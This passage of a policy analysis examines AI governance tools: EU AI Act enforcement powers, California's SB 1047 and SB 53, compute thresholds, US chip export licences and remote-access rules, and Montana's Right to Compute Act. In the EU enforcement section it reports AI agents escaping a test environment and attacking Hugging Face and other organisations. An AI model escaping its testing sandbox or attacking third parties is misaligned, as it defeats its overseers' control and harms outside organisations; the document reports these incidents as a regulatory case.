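The Commission's access can be extensive. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, the procedural rules of July 2026, mentions model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging so that the provider cannot watch the tests. The Commission must specify the access it wants, and that access must suit the evaluation's objectives. Before appointing outside experts, it must consider their business ties to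 providers. These rules do much to solve the problem that a developer controls the evidence about its own product.

Under Article 93, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a provider to comply with its obligations or to restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It may also ask the provider to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk.

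The article mentions a serious and substantiated concern only for the second of these measures, the demand for better safeguards. Read literally, it requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand better safeguards but not before it can demand a recall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the whole article as a response to noncompliance or serious systemic risk, with withdrawal as the most extreme case. That reading is more sensible, because a court applying the proportionality test would probably ask why a recall was necessary if nobody had established that safeguards would fail. Still, this limit on recalls depends on how the court interprets "necessary", since the article sets no evidentiary standard for them.

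Article 94 of the Act adds some protection by applying the EU's general rules on product supervision. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can skip this step in an emergency. Measures under Article 93 are called requests, but a provider that refuses one risks a fine.

| Step | Who has to justify it | What they have to show |
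|---|---|---|
| Classification above 10^25 FLOP | The provider, if it objects | That the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk |
| Designation below the threshold | The Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Evaluation | The Commission | That existing information is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Order to reduce a risk | The Commission | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
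| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Urgent interim order | The Commission | A risk of serious damage and, at first sight, a breach of the Act |

The last row comes from the procedural rules of July 2026, which let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. This is the closest the EU comes to refusing a licence. Such an order requires urgency and a prima facie breach, meaning one that appears likely on a first look at the evidence. The rules rest mainly on two provisions about how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings, so a company subject to an order could argue that procedural rules cannot create a new power to block a product.

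### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The EU had just postponed many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, but it left the rules on general-purpose models in place, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on August 26.) One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Another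 went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could help it check what companies declare.

In July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases and where necessary" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

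The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic again on November 6. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Companies cannot report what they don't know, which is a reason for the Commission to use its power to evaluate.

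In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales.

It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research activities, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape from a testing environment. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have no way to address harm that a model causes before release, even though it classifies models by training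 compute.

### California's veto and its second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was much stronger than the law now in force. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered modified versions if the modification alone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

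The cost condition spared smaller companies, but it would also have exempted larger training runs as chips became cheaper. With chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $139 million and the law would apply, but at $1.40 it would cost about $97 million and be exempt.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a very costly cyberattack, and it could not have released the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year. Companies renting out large amounts of compute would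 have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

SB 1047 was not a licensing law, because it did not require developers to get official permission. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. But a developer unsure what risk a court would later call unreasonable might have held back a model even though no official had examined it.

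Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He accepted, though, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

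Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, written safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It left out the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the checks on compute customers and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A large developer that does not follow its published safety plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

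Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models applies equally to SB 53, but mistakes have milder consequences under that law. If a harmless model meets the compute threshold, its developer publishes some documents unnecessarily. Under SB 1047, the developer would have paid for audits and safety controls and perhaps delayed a useful product. Most of the difference between the vetoed bill and the signed one is that SB 53 imposes lighter duties, which make a crude trigger easier to defend.

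### How fast a threshold loses its meaning

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given ability after t years is the original amount divided by g^t. With a threefold yearly gain, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, after three years. A model with that ability would then fall below both the California and EU thresholds.

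The threefold figure is close to the central estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Using results from 2012 to 2023, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in early 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. The 44-fold gain that Narayanan and Kapoor cite for image classifiers is equivalent to only about 1.7-fold a year.

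| Assumed yearly gain | Compute after three years for an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes only 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |

Ball's estimate of a tenfold yearly fall does not belong in this table because it concerns cost and so includes cheaper chips.

These averages may exaggerate what a small developer can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain comes from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Progress has been much slower for small models. The estimates also concern general performance at predicting text, and nobody has shown that the compute needed for a specific dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, falls at the same rate.

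A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as companies spend more on training. By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. So the EU's threshold may cover models that are no longer near the frontier while missing efficient ones with the capabilities that alarmed legislators.

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements as one reason. But an authority has to raise the threshold to follow the frontier and lower it to keep track of a particular dangerous ability. The Commission has said the threshold is under review. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legal definitions every year from 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

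### Compute that the simple estimate misses

The formula used for Llama applies to a model trained in a single pass through a large body of text. Developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good answers. Generating the attempts also takes compute, and that amount can't be calculated from the number of parameters and the size of the original text alone.

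SB 53 expressly counts compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications, and the AI Act's preamble counts compute used for activities intended to improve a model before deployment, including generating synthetic training data. But the total is hard to check because it covers many separate runs and perhaps compute used by other models.

Neither law counts the compute used to run a model after training. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 percent when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much compute to answer. Its training compute was the same in both cases. The number of copies running also matters, and training compute does not reflect it. According to ECO, more than 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

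Epoch also estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable on most tasks. OpenAI did not publish the totals, but it appeared to have put more work into improving a smaller model after its initial training. If the estimate is right, a threshold set between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

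Sara Hooker concludes in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the existing thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain. One version of this problem had already appeared in President Biden's 2023 order, which set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations but used 10^23, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

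### A first filter, and the alternative of regulating the company

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as the best available way to identify general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Training compute is known early and easy to calculate, and a developer that cuts it to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. They argue that the choice of safeguards should be based on tests of what a model can do rather than on compute.

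This defence is persuasive within limits, and most of the objections above are compatible with it. A filter may select some harmless models if the next step is accurate and takes little effort. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because nobody then examines it. The EU's arrangement handles both errors better than California's, which allows no exceptions to its threshold in either direction. The Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold, and a company can contest its classification above it.

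The alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), suggest a trigger based on the developer, such as annual spending of $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would then cover how the company manages risk across all its work, including security, internal use of unreleased models and experiments that never lead to a product. A company could not escape them by training a more efficient model or splitting a project into smaller runs.

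The July attack on Hugging Face is a good argument for this approach. The failure was in how a company ran its tests, and a duty to run tests securely need not depend on whether the model was on the market or how many operations its training took.

SB 53 already uses company revenue to assign its heavier duties, which apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year. Revenue is a poor trigger, though, because a laboratory with billions from investors and no product has almost none, however powerful its models are. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory, but it would miss a small team that develops a dangerous capability on a small budget, and it might include a large company whose AI research is harmless.

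A sensible law could use both triggers, spending to determine which companies must have secure laboratories and report accidents, and compute to determine which models should be tested first. Neither is a reason to take a particular model off the market. To do that, an authority needs evidence about what the model can do and why its safeguards are inadequate.

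## Export licences for AI chips and the 2025 diffusion rule

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, whereas neither the EU nor California requires developers to get permission before a large training run. Chip exports are the one area where a government has licensed access to large-scale compute, so there is some practice to examine as well as proposals.

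The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides on these licences. Its decisions depend heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant has an unusually good case. Under a presumption of approval, they normally grant one. Under case-by-case review, they have no default.

In January 2025, just before the Biden administration ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to every destination. It also covered the weights of some AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of this "diffusion rule".

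### Country groups, caps and closed models

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800.

The rule divided the world into three groups, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains.

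| Group | Examples | Treatment of chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | No individual licence for companies based there, on certain conditions |
| Most other countries | India, Poland | Presumption of approval up to a national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Presumption of denial |

CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists only 18 members of the favoured group besides the United States. For countries in the middle group, Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) gives a standard national cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. Governments that gave Washington assurances could get a higher cap. It also describes several exceptions to the licence requirement. Small buyers could import the equivalent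 of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and data centre operators could apply for approval as trusted users if they accepted security conditions.

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies from the close-partner group could receive these weights without an individual licence, except at sites in the embargoed countries. They also had to store the weights in a facility that met requirements for cybersecurity and staff vetting, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

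Open-weight models were exempt, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. The exemption makes sense in terms of marginal risk, because a licence cannot protect weights that anyone can download. Oddly, it also meant that a developer might need permission to send its model to one customer in India, but not to publish the same model worldwide.

### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on a February 2024 US intelligence assessment that AI could support military operations, cyberattacks and mass surveillance and help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Its most detailed example was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which might enable non-experts to produce a weapon cheaply by giving them instructions and helping them correct their mistakes.

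BIS gave a more specific reason than "national security", since it named an attacker and explained how the model would help. Its evidence was weaker. It cited the intelligence assessment and a Department of Homeland Security report on what AI might make possible, but neither measured what a novice can do with a model. Hong and colleagues later measured this in a laboratory trial.

The example also fits the remedy badly. A non-expert who wants a weapon needs access to a finished model, not 50,000 chips. The control on weights addresses this risk more directly, but its threshold was a thousand times the one Biden's 2023 order set for biological models, so it could have missed a specialised model of the kind BIS described.

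The military argument fits chips better. When BIS introduced its first controls in 2022, it had determined that certain foreign armed forces would use advanced AI for planning, logistics and autonomous systems, including radar and electronic warfare. A state that wants to develop such systems itself needs a great deal of compute, so a shortage can slow it.

BIS justified requiring licences for countries that were not themselves a threat by citing the risk of theft and diversion, meaning that a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not have bought them. It cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Those reports are good evidence for checking who owns a buyer, but weaker evidence for capping the number of chips that Poland may import.

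BIS also justified the rule by quoting the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. US export law can therefore support a chip licence requirement even if nobody has shown that the chips would contribute to an accident or an attack.

### Withdrawal before enforcement

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department said the rule would have burdened companies, held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

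These objections concern the rule's cost and reach, not whether the dangers BIS had described four months earlier were real. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence of whether they would have reduced diversion. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026, and the older licence requirement for China remained in force throughout.

### The H200 and the limits of a US licence

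In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026), the H200 was roughly 18 months behind the company's best products, which remained off-limits. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review.

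Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on US-approved H200 sales to China. Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen their own customers. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, which then incurred a 25 percent tariff on their way through the country.

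Only the screening and perhaps the testing have much to do with misuse. The limits on quantity protect American buyers and the American lead. The 25 percent tariff raises money but does not address the risk that a Chinese company will train an unsafe model. None of these conditions requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities or to protect their weights from theft.

By May 2026 the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). The limit seems to be per company, since EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May. The records carry the label "Approved, not shipped".

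Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressured staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, their account is a warning for anyone designing an AI licence, because case-by-case review protects the public only if officials are free to take their time and refuse applications.

Few of the chips arrived. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers for the quarter ending October 25, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. That quarter's sales cannot include all of them, because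 the price would then have been only $4,000 per chip. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

For much of 2026, China's import policy did more than US export policy to keep H200s out of China. Anyone who attributes a chip shortage in China that year to US licensing has to separate the effects of the two policies.

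### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that cannot import chips can rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not itself subject to export rules, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. On November 16, 2026, it released a rule that changes this for large amounts of compute. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

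A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

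If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 750 chips need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. The 75,000 H200s that one approved Chinese company could apparently buy would perform 10^26 in about 39 days. The United States therefore requires a licence to rent a Chinese company 750 chips in Malaysia, but has approved sales of a hundred times that number. Part of the difference is that renting gives access to newer chips that BIS will not license for sale to China. But rented chips also stay in a third country, where the provider can cut the customer off, so if the aim is control, the rule should be milder for renting than for buying.

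Data centres must also find out who owns their customers. If a customer will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of companies in the embargoed countries.

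The checks under the 2026 rule depend on where a customer's owners are based, so they differ from identity checks meant to catch criminals. A European criminal group could pass them, but a Chinese company that designs medicines would need a licence once it rented enough compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a check aimed at misuse, in which US cloud companies would verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist malicious hacking.

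The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) mentions a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates as well. This approach is much closer to narrow tailoring than a worldwide licence with national caps. Mandatory disclosure is an even lighter measure that is possible in some places. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

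It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal authority to restrict remote access to AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. BIS can argue that it is regulating the use of chips already subject to US export law. But if a court decides that it is regulating a service, its earlier appeal to Congress will weaken its case.

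### Whether the licences reduce the danger

The evidence on smuggling suggests that the licensing system is leaky. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000, nearly three times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a country in the middle group over three years. The width of the range matters as much as the median, because a licensing authority that cannot tell whether 10,000 or 300,000 chips were smuggled does not know how well its licences work.

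It is also hard to prove that chips have been diverted. The Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed has come under scrutiny over possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China, though it says it complies with the law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies favoured putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, which the Commerce Department had not done, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

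The controls still have some effect despite smuggling, because illegal chips cost more, arrive irregularly and come without the manufacturer's support. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. Later that year DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and BIS restricted in 2023. The controls evidently constrained DeepSeek but did not stop it from producing a strong model.

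V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. A customer with 750 similar chips could complete it in a little over five months, so the new rule on renting would not prevent another run of that size. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on chips will allow more capable models, just as a fixed threshold for training compute will.

Whether China can replace American chips with its own is harder to judge. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them that year. BIS later approved more than four times as many American chips for China in six months, which suggests that the controls had been keeping out chips that China could not quickly replace. But the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own, and by 2026 Beijing was willing to leave hundreds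 of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong. It may have been confident in domestic chips, or it may have accepted slower progress to build up its industry. Engadget also reports Chinese concern that the American chips contain hidden vulnerabilities.

These studies and statements are moderate evidence that licences have limited the compute available to Chinese developers. They are much weaker evidence that licences have made a biological attack, a cyberattack or an accident less likely, because none of them measures those risks.

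### Strategic advantage and safety

Critics say that chip licensing is really meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and there is official support for this reading. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule partly because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 chip rules as aimed at delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry.

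People have defended looser controls on the same ground. Kessler argued that selling the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, wanted AI systems around the world to run on American technology. The two camps disagree about whether refusing or selling chips does more for the US position, a dispute that has little bearing on the danger a model might pose.

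Supporters of the controls can reply that delaying a rival is a safety measure. A developer with a comfortable lead can postpone a release to repair its safeguards, while one whose rival is a month behind may feel unable to. The controls would also delay the military and surveillance uses that BIS described in 2022. And if only a few companies can train frontier models, governments have fewer parties to supervise or bring into an agreement.

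This reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the extra time would be used for safety. A country determined to win a race may use it to move further ahead. The controls may also make the rival less willing to share information about accidents or accept common limits. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the November rule by promising countermeasures.

The break-even rule shows why the aims of strategic advantage and safety require different evidence. Suppose that licences delay Chinese developers by a year. That delay is enough to achieve the strategic aim. For the safety aim, suppose also that models trained in China account for a tenth of the expected harm from AI-assisted attacks, and that the delay prevents a quarter of that tenth. Then r, the share of the total expected harm that the licences remove, is 0.025. With the earlier example's cost of $1 billion and harm of $100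 billion, the licences are worth their cost only if the probability of the harm exceeds 40 percent. Someone who expects Chinese models to cause most of the harm will get a much lower threshold, but has to argue for that expectation with more than a count of the chips that China did not receive.

Proof that a model can help people attack hospitals is a reason to restrict what it does for Americans as well as for foreigners, and the model would be just as dangerous if the United States were two years ahead. The distinction between preventing harm and keeping a national lead also matters for the June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5, which applied export control to a finished model.

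In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed basing chip controls more directly on safety, through an agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI, and states without certification could not import advanced chips. Each government could also make domestic access to large numbers of chips depend on assessing risks before training, protecting model weights and accepting audits of data centres.

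Under Belfield's proposal, a country could gain access by changing its behaviour. The US licence requirement, by contrast, depends on where a company is based, so a Chinese company would face it even if it tested its models more carefully than any American one. The proposal would also give the agency something relevant to inspect, though Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

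This approach has a serious weakness, because a state could adopt the required rules, import several hundred thousand chips and then expel the inspectors, and the chips would still work. Belfield suggests a registry of chips, random audits and eventually controls built into the hardware. Until such controls work reliably, exporters would have to deliver the chips in small batches or accept that their most important decision comes before the first large shipment.

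## Laws and court rulings that require the state to prove necessity

Montana's Right to Compute Act requires officials who want to restrict computing to justify the restriction, whereas a company that wants to sell advanced chips to China has to persuade US officials to allow it. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the act on April 16, 2025, and according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), no other state had enacted such a law. The act's sponsor, Republican state senator Daniel Zolnikov, had earlier won passage of a law protecting Bitcoin miners.

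### What the Montana standard demands

Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), a restriction on owning computational resources or using them lawfully must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

"Demonstrably" means that the authority must give evidence for its grounds, not merely assert them, although the act does not say whether an expert forecast would be enough or whether only a test result or a past incident would do. "Necessary" means that no milder measure would work. "Narrowly tailored" limits the scope of the restriction to what its purpose requires. A "compelling government interest" is one "of the highest order in protecting the public", and the act repeats the test for a milder alternative here by adding that less restrictive means must be unable to achieve that interest.

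Montana uses the language of strict scrutiny for restrictions on computational resources, which include hardware, software, algorithms and even analogue tools. A home computer therefore gets the same protection as a data centre. The restrictions that officials must justify include permits, conditions and tests.

The act lists four examples of compelling interests: risk planning for AI-controlled critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and action against nuisances from data centres. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits weapons and cyberattacks, the harms that supporters of frontier licensing fear most.

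Federal law and private companies are outside the act. Export controls apply in Montana as they do elsewhere, and a cloud company can still turn a customer away. The act also imposes a duty of its own. An operator that lets an AI system make consequential decisions in a power plant, water system or other critical facility must write a risk management policy. Legislators removed an earlier requirement that operators be able to disable the AI and return to human control. (Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026) still lists a shutdown mechanism among the law's requirements, but the enacted text contains none.)

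The act constrains cities, counties and state agencies much more than the legislature that passed it. It protects only "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful. It is also an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can pass a licensing law that overrides it, or declare that the new law meets the act's standard. Only the state constitution could stop that, and the legislature cannot settle by statute what the constitution means.

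Courts may also have trouble with the act's reference to restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A judge could read this phrase as a description of every such restriction, or as an extra condition that a challenger has to prove. In the second case, many disputes will end before the state has to prove anything.

### The model bill and other states

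The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts model bills for state legislators, has published an almost identical text, the *Right to Compute Act*, which leaves out the duty to write a risk policy for critical infrastructure. In April 2026, a group that monitors state limits on local government was tracking five right-to-compute measures in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, most of which drew on ALEC's model, according to LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026).

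New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026) records a 15–0 committee vote and House passage on March 11, 2026. In May the Senate sent the bill to interim study, and it did not become law. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 108 submissions, with 96 opposing the bill and 11 supporting it, though such a tally may reflect who organised best. A proposed state constitutional amendment, which would have bound the legislature as well, also failed.

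Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that an Idaho bill did not get past committee. Arizona enacted a much narrower law in 2025 that stops local governments from restricting the computing power people use at home. No other state appears to have adopted the full Montana standard by spring 2026.

These laws are more likely to affect a county's dispute with a data centre than to affect a frontier training run. But they are the clearest attempt in American legislation to make the state demonstrate danger, so it is worth working out how that standard would affect an AI licence.

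### A Montana licence for large training runs

If a Montana agency used its general public safety powers to require a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations, a developer planning such a run in the state could challenge the requirement, because the act expressly covers permits.

The agency could probably show a compelling interest if it named a specific harm, such as cyberattacks that shut down hospitals. "AI safety" alone would be too vague. Keeping ahead of China would be a poor reason for a state permit, because the federal government controls trade and foreign policy.

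Necessity would be much harder to prove. The agency would need evidence that models of this size are likely to have the dangerous ability. It would also have to explain why it must intervene before training rather than before release. It could argue that a model might be stolen or used internally before release. It could also cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but that attack better supports a rule on secure testing than a permit requirement for training. The agency would also have to show that notification, security standards and mandatory tests backed by fines would not be enough.

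The developer would argue that the rule is poorly tailored because the compute threshold covers some harmless models and misses smaller dangerous ones. The agency could narrow the rule by exempting developers that keep the model in a secure facility and share their test results. The exemption would improve the agency's chances in court, but by adding it the agency would concede that security and testing matter more than the permit.

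The developer's best argument might be that it could move the run to Wyoming and still sell the same model in Montana. In the break-even rule, r, the share of the expected harm that the permit removes, would then be close to zero. If r were 0.001 and the harm $100 billion, a cost of no more than $100 million would be justified, even if the harm were certain. A court could accept every claim about the danger and still strike down the permit, because a single state's permit would do so little to reduce the danger. A federal licence would largely avoid this problem.

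### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

The First Amendment to the US Constitution binds the federal government as well as the states, and it makes prior restraints especially hard to defend. In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the "Pentagon Papers", a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled for the newspapers, holding in an unsigned opinion that a prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" of unconstitutionality and that the government had not met its burden of justifying one.

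The justices disagreed about what proof would have been enough. Hugo Black thought that no court could ban the publication of news, and called "security" a "broad, vague generality". William Brennan accepted a very narrow exception, for example to keep troop movements secret in wartime. He objected that the government had argued only that publication "could" or "might" do harm, and he rejected any restraint based on "surmise or conjecture".

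In the U.S. Supreme Court case *New York Times Co. v. United States*, Justice Potter Stewart wrote the words that lawyers now quote most. He believed the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only one other justice joined his opinion, so his wording is influential but is not the Court's holding.

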